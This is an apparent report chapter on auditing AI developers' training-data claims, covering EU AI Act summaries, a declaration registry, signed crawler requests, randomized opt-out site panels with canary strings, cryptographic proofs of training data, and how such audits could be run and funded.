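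## What an audit of AI developers at scale would need

Courts and regulators usually examine a company after someone becomes suspicious of it. An audit of many developers would instead test the same claims for all of them. It can test only claims that an observation could contradict, so the table lists seven typical claims and the evidence that would bear on each.

| Claim | What could contradict it | Who could observe it | Would finding nothing confirm the claim? |
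|---|---|---|---|
| these are all our crawlers | the developer's chatbot or model repeats text that a site gave only to some other visitor | a site owner who gives each visitor different text | no, an undeclared crawler may have missed the test sites |
| our crawler obeys robots.txt | the crawler reads a ban and then fetches a barred page | the site owner | partly, if the test sites are a random sample |
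| we collected pages between these dates | a verified visit outside the period | a site owner with old logs | no |
| these are the domains we took most from | a domain that supplied more text is missing from the list | someone with access to the training data; a site owner's log gives only a hint | only with access to all the data |
| we used these public datasets | the model has learned random strings found only in another dataset | anyone who can obtain the model's token probabilities | no |
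| we did not train on user data | a later model has learned a random string that a user typed into the chatbot | any user, if the model's probabilities are available | no, the trace may be too faint |
| we removed opted-out content | a canary from an opted-out site shows up in the model, or the page is in the training data | the publisher, or an auditor with access to the data | only with access to all the data |

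Outsiders can make most of these observations, but the robots.txt row is the only one where their finding no contradictions is evidence that the developer does what it declares. Even there, the auditor has to choose the test sites at random in advance.

### Declarations that a program can compare

An auditor has to find a claim before testing it. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the EU template as a six-page word-processor file, and each developer publishes its completed copy wherever it likes. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard describes collecting these summaries into a dataset. Most were PDFs, but Microsoft used a text file, and Hugging Face put the summary for its SmolLM3 model in an interactive widget, so Maynard had to extract the text from the widget's source code. No official list of summaries exists, so nobody can be sure of having found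 them all.

A public registry would solve this. The AI Act already requires the registration of high-risk AI systems in an EU database, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, explain, so the idea is not new to EU law. Each summary would be a record with fixed fields. For an imaginary developer, part of it could look like this:

```
model: Example-1
record-version: 3
published: 2026-09-02
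crawler: ExampleBot
own-crawl: 2024-03 to 2026-07
public-dataset: CC-MAIN-2025-05
opt-out-signals: robots.txt, Content-Usage
opt-outs-as-of: fetch
user-data: ExampleChat
```

Most values are identifiers that a program can look up elsewhere. The crawler's name is the one used in robots.txt files, and `CC-MAIN-2025-05` identifies one release of Common Crawl. The `opt-outs-as-of` line shows whether the developer follows the opt-out in force when it fetched a page or a later one. OpenAI's summary does not specify this.

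The registry should also keep every earlier version of each promise, because developers change their promises, as OpenAI did with the one about ChatGPT-User. At present, an auditor can read an old promise only if someone saved a copy.

Developers can still give vague answers in a fixed format, but restricting what each field accepts can limit this. A field that accepts only release identifiers would reject "includes text from Common Crawl". If the only other accepted entry is "withheld", a program can count how often each developer withholds a value. Developers with a real trade secret could give the value to the AI Office and note this in the public field.

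### Crawlers that sign their requests

An auditor who finds a barred fetch in a server log has to show who made it. A user agent is easy to fake, and not all operators publish their IP addresses. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the standards body IETF, replaces the name with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

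1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. The crawler uses the private key to sign parts of each request. It adds three headers: `Signature-Agent` holds the address of the public key, `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts and the expiry time, and `Signature` holds the signature itself.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can store the key for later requests.

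A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. An impostor who copies the name GPTBot cannot sign with OpenAI's key.

Signatures would also make logs better evidence in a dispute, because a site owner could invent an ordinary log line but could not forge the crawler's signature. However, the draft lets crawlers sign only the site's name and not the page, and such a signature is valid for any page on the site until it expires. A dishonest site owner could take the signature from a permitted request for robots.txt and attach it to a log line for a barred page. For an audit, crawlers should sign the complete address, which the draft allows but does not require. The auditor also has to archive the public keys, since operators replace them. Because the crawler's signature does not cover what the site sent back, the auditor also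 needs an independent party to keep dated copies of the robots.txt files.

Adoption has started, mostly with software that acts for users. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI signs the requests of its browsing agent Operator, and Google is experimenting with signatures for its own agent. The content delivery networks Cloudflare and Akamai, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel check signatures for their customers. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* says that Anthropic and Perplexity also publish keys. A published key does not show which of a company's crawlers use it, and an audit of training needs signatures from GPTBot and ClaudeBot in particular. The protocol is still a working-group draft, dated 1 September 2026.

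Developers have a practical reason to sign their crawlers' requests. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, sent the 10,000 most popular sites pairs of requests that differed only in the user agent. Of the sites that served an ordinary Chrome browser, 21% refused a request labelled ChatGPT-User, and 5.7% refused one labelled as an unknown research bot. The sites' robots.txt files did not declare 88% of the refusals of AI fetchers. A crawler that gives its true name therefore currently loses access that it would keep by posing as a browser. Verification restores much of the lost access. In a smaller test, Anthropic's fetcher, which sites can verify by its IP address, received 77% of the pages that were refused to an unverified request using its name.

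Signatures don't help auditors identify a crawler that hides. Meunier and Major intend the protocol for honest operators and state that an unsigned request reveals nothing about its sender. To attribute unsigned visits, auditors would have to rely on planted text or on the timing and behaviour that Kang and colleagues used to identify browsing agents.

A signature also doesn't show why a crawler visited a page, and many crawlers collect pages for both search and training. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, proposes a machine-readable card on which an operator states a crawler's identity, purpose and expected request rate. The stated purpose would still be unverified, but it would be specific enough for later evidence to contradict.

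### A panel of sites with random opt-outs

Studies of crawlers have so far used between one and a few dozen sites. A larger audit could recruit 2,000 ordinary-looking sites and randomly assign half of them to post a training opt-out before their first page goes online. The other half would post no opt-out. Sites that choose to opt out differ from the rest in popularity and content, but random assignment would make the two groups similar apart from the opt-out.

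Suppose that one developer's crawler fetches no barred page from any of the 1,000 opted-out sites in a year. If the crawler violated opt-outs on a share *p* of such sites, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

If the crawler fetches barred pages from none of 1,000 sampled sites, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. When no violations are found, dividing three by the number of sites approximates this bound, so 100 sites would give 3%. If the crawler fetched barred pages from one of the 1,000 sites, the bound would rise to about 0.5%.

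The open sites provide a baseline for interpreting this result. If the crawler fetched pages from 400 of the 1,000 open sites, it probably would have visited only about 400 of the sites that ban it, even without the ban. Among those 400, the bound is about 3/400, or 0.75%. If the crawler visited no open sites, the audit provides no evidence about whether it obeys bans.

The calculation also treats sites as independent tests, which they are not if many share a platform. If the 1,000 sites came from 50 platforms, and the crawler always treated a platform's sites alike, there would be only 50 independent tests and the bound would be 6%. The panel should therefore include sites on many hosts and several forms of opt-out.

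A panel meant to represent a national web should draw its sites from the domain registry rather than from Common Crawl's lists. Those lists miss many opted-out sites, and in the five countries that Lawenda studied, they cover only 13% to 31% of registered domains.

Even a bound of 0.3% applies only to fetches by the declared crawler, from sites like those in the panel, during that year. It does not cover:

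- copies in Common Crawl or in data that the developer bought;
- visits by a crawler that the developer has not declared;
- the same text on other people's sites, in pirate libraries or in users' conversations;
- pages that the developer collected before the audit began.

A large newspaper may also fare worse than the small test sites in the panel, because its text is worth more to a developer.

### Canaries on both halves of the panel

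Planted strings can cover some of the routes that a server log misses. Each site in the panel would publish its own randomly drawn string, called a canary, and the auditor would later test whether new models assign it unusual probability. This works however the text reached the developer, as long as the canary survived filtering and left a trace in the model.

An audit would need canaries on both the open and the opted-out sites in its panel, because training may leave too little trace to detect. If the test can't detect canaries from the open sites, a failure to detect those from the opted-out sites isn't evidence of compliance.

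Suppose the auditor counts a canary as a hit when it ranks in the top 5% of its unused alternatives. Chance alone produces about 50 hits per 1,000 sites. If the open half has 150 hits and the opted-out half has 52, the developer has clearly trained on open sites, and the opted-out result is consistent with chance. But the uncertainty is much greater than for the log. The opted-out result is also consistent with an excess of up to about 14 hits, compared with 100 in the open half, so the developer could have trained on opted-out sites up to about 14% as often as on open ones.

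A panel of this kind tests a policy, but publishers often want to know about their own articles. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these tasks and notes that rights holders often need an itemised list of suspicious documents. The 52 hits would make a poor list because chance explains nearly all of them.

### How developers could recognise the test

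A developer that recognised the panel of sites could obey opt-outs there and ignore them elsewhere. The canary experiment by Seiden and colleagues had several features that might reveal such a panel. They bought 20 new domains, hosted them all with Google Cloud and helped crawlers find them with hidden links on three personal websites and a laboratory's site. Each page also changed from visitor to visitor, so a crawler could detect the experiment by requesting a page twice under different names.

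Recruiting existing sites would help most, because they have real histories, different hosts and their own readers. Shops, clubs and local newspapers could let a coin flip decide whether a new section of their site carries an opt-out, which would be in place before the section opens. Most sites should show every visitor the same single canary, in an ordinary form such as an invented part number, and only a few should vary the text between visitors. The auditor should keep the list of sites secret and replace some of them each year.

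The auditor can also check whether a crawler treats panel sites differently from other sites. After the results are in, owners of randomly chosen sites outside the panel could donate their logs for the same period. If the crawler obeyed every ban in the panel but broke many elsewhere, its developer has probably identified the panel. A developer that is unsure which sites are tests can avoid detection only by obeying the bans on every site that might be one.

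### Private queries against the training data

An auditor with access to the training data could search it for the panel's pages instead of relying on faint statistical traces. But developers have reason to refuse open access, because the data include licensed works, personal details and trade secrets. The auditor also has reason to hide its queries, because a developer that saw them would learn which sites are in the panel and could remove those sites from the data before the next audit.

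Cryptographers have built search systems for similar situations. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), a user sends an encrypted query to the owner of a private document collection. The owner computes the matches without learning the query, and the user can open only a fixed number of documents. The system searches by similarity of meaning, so it could find a page even if the developer had slightly edited it. An audit would need to reveal even less to the user, perhaps only whether a close match exists.

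This design relies on the owner to carry out the computation honestly, which an auditor cannot assume. In *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026), the user checks answers against a digest, a short code calculated from the whole index. If the provider changed the index, the code would no longer match. According to the paper, peers or auditors must confirm the digest independently, because otherwise the check only appears to verify the answers.

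An audit of training data must also establish that the digest matches the data the developer actually used. Otherwise, a developer could build a clean index, publish its digest and train on something else. ZkAudit, as described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), addresses this in two stages. The developer first commits to its dataset and model weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of a chosen calculation on the committed data, such as a search for certain pages.

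Until such proofs are practical for large models, the panel's open sites offer a partial check on the index. If many of their canaries leave a clear trace in the model but none are in the index, the index is incomplete. If the index contains the open sites' canaries but none of the 1,000 opted-out ones, the 0.3% bound extends to every route by which the opted-out sites' text could have entered the index. The developer could still have kept a separate, undeclared dataset.

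### Proof of training data

A proof of training data would rule out such a dataset. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define it as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that a given dataset produced a given model. Their version starts with a random seed that the developer has to calculate from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₐ), *r*)

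Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. The documents are *d*₁ to *d*ₐ, and *r* is a number the developer picks. The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the documents in training. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order, so the developer cannot train on one dataset and later find another that fits the same run.

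During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It then hands the verifier the data, the code and all the checkpoints. The verifier recalculates the seed and tests whether each checkpoint fits the documents that supposedly came just before it. Models briefly fit recent training text better than other text, which the researchers measure as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss of *W* on held-out documents − loss of *W* on *d*

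where *W* is a checkpoint. *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model has seen *d*. Testing 1% of the documents this way adds only about 1.3% to the computing cost of the original training. Where something looks wrong, the verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results, allowing for small differences between computers.

The scheme caught several kinds of forgery on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. But for opt-outs, the important forgery is training on extra documents without declaring them. The test of *M* cannot detect this, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Retraining can, but only if the verifier picks the right segment of the run. When the researchers added undeclared computer code equal to 5% of the data in one of the 18 segments, the weights changed by a suspicious amount. The code came to about 25 million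 tokens, as much text as some 250 novels. Choi and colleagues concede that their method misses small additions and "thus cannot yet detect copyright violations".

Two other limits affect current models. The developer must know all the data before training, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training examples during training. The verifier also sees the data and the weights, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training run. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed proving that a developer had not used certain data as unsolved.

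Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, come closer to solving it by recording every training step. Software on the developer's machines stores a hash of the data in each step and a compressed fingerprint of the model before and after it. It signs these records and links them in a chain, so that nobody can remove or change one afterwards. It also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. The verifier needs to check only the chain and the final model, and can ask whether a particular text was in the training data.

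On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma detected nearly all undeclared additions large enough to plant harmful behaviour in a model. A developer that wants to hide a few books could spread them over far fewer steps. If only the repeated steps can expose the fraud, the chance of catching *k* falsified steps is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

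That gives odds of 95% for 300 steps but 1% for a single step. With the batch size that Choi and colleagues used, a single step could include four or five novels. Repeating more steps would raise the odds but place a greater burden on the developer.

The scheme also relies on the developer being unable to alter the recording software, which runs in scrambled form on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. It would be hard to uphold against a laboratory with skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake. A search by hash can miss a page that the developer rewrote before training. The record starts when training starts, so it does not show where a text came from or whether an opt-out was in force. It also would not show whether the declared synthetic data came from another model trained on opted-out books.

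Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a statement about secret data mathematically, without trusted software. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. The developer must commit to the data beforehand. Proving every step of a large training run is still too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters, and the largest models are many thousands of times bigger.

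Proofs of a single property take much less computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a stated score on texts chosen by an auditor. The computation required does not depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) builds such a proof for language models. The score does not directly reveal anything about the training data, but an auditor could use the panel's canaries and their unused alternatives as the texts, and so get reliable canary results from a model whose weights and probabilities are secret. The developer would have to commit to its weights before seeing the texts. This may be the most useful near-term application of these proofs, because it needs no record of the training run.

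### Who would run the audit and pay for it

Developers could audit themselves at the lowest cost, since they already have the data. But according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not find internal audits credible and rarely see the results. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act provides for notified bodies, independent organisations that EU countries appoint to check compliance, but it gives them no role in checking the training data of general-purpose models.

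The organisations best placed to run a panel all have interests of their own. Publishers have the sites and logs, but some are suing the developers. According to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, 36% of the world's most visited sites use Cloudflare's network, so the company could recruit sites quickly. But nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers, and it sells tools for controlling crawlers. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests a public data trust, which would hold training data on the public's behalf and verify what developers do with it. According to the paper, commercial concerns would probably make developers reluctant to hand over their training records.

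Dividing the work would reduce these conflicts. A university or non-profit could choose the sites, keep them secret and publish the test rules in advance. Hosting companies and publishers would supply logs without deciding what counts as a violation. The AI Office would handle the work that requires internal data, because it can compel developers to answer. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so the university or non-profit researchers could in principle do this part too.

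Registering 2,000 new domains for the panel would cost only about $20,000 a year, at roughly $10 each, and recruited sites would not need new domains. Most of the money would go to staff, computing for model tests and payments to site owners. If developers fund the audit, each should pay a fixed fee into a common pool, so that none can choose its auditor or withdraw funding after a bad result. Public grants would avoid this conflict of interest but could end before a panel has run long enough to cover new models.

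### Legal protection for auditors

Running a panel carries little legal risk because the crawlers come to the auditor's own sites, but testing chatbots is riskier. A developer's terms of service may forbid automated queries, and the developer can close an auditor's account. Seiden and colleagues had to automate queries through the web pages of several chatbots that offered no suitable programming interface, and they typed questions by hand where bot protections blocked automation. Extracting long passages also involves copying protected text, and an auditor who names a company may face a defamation claim.

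The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for training data. A useful protection for auditors would cover good-faith tests that follow a published protocol, limit the load on the service and do not redistribute extracted works. It would also stop developers from suspending accounts because of an audit. In return, auditors would send each developer the evidence some weeks before publication and print its reply. This would protect developers too, since some apparent violations that auditors log will turn out to be the auditors' own errors.

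### When vague declarations do better

An audit that only counts contradictions would reward developers for saying little. Suppose the registry has 20 required fields. One developer gives specific answers in all 20, and the audit contradicts one of them. Another gives specific answers in two fields and generalities in the rest, and the audit contradicts none of them. The first developer has a contradiction rate of 5% and the second 0%, although the first has, as far as anyone can test, told the public far more that is true.

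Publishing the result for every field avoids this distortion:

| | Contradicted | Tested without contradiction | Too vague to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| specific developer | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| vague developer | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The auditor should not combine these numbers into a single score, because any weighting would let developers make up for less accuracy with more disclosure, or the reverse. A false statement about pirated books is also much more serious than a wrong date.

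An auditor can still test some of the fields that a developer fills in vaguely. If a developer promises to respect opt-outs without saying which ones, the auditor can apply the broadest reasonable reading and report which reading it used. The developer could then avoid a bad result only by stating a narrower promise, which site owners could read before deciding whether to block its crawler. If no reading is testable, only a regulator can force a better answer. The AI Office could use the public count of vague fields to decide where to send its requests for information.
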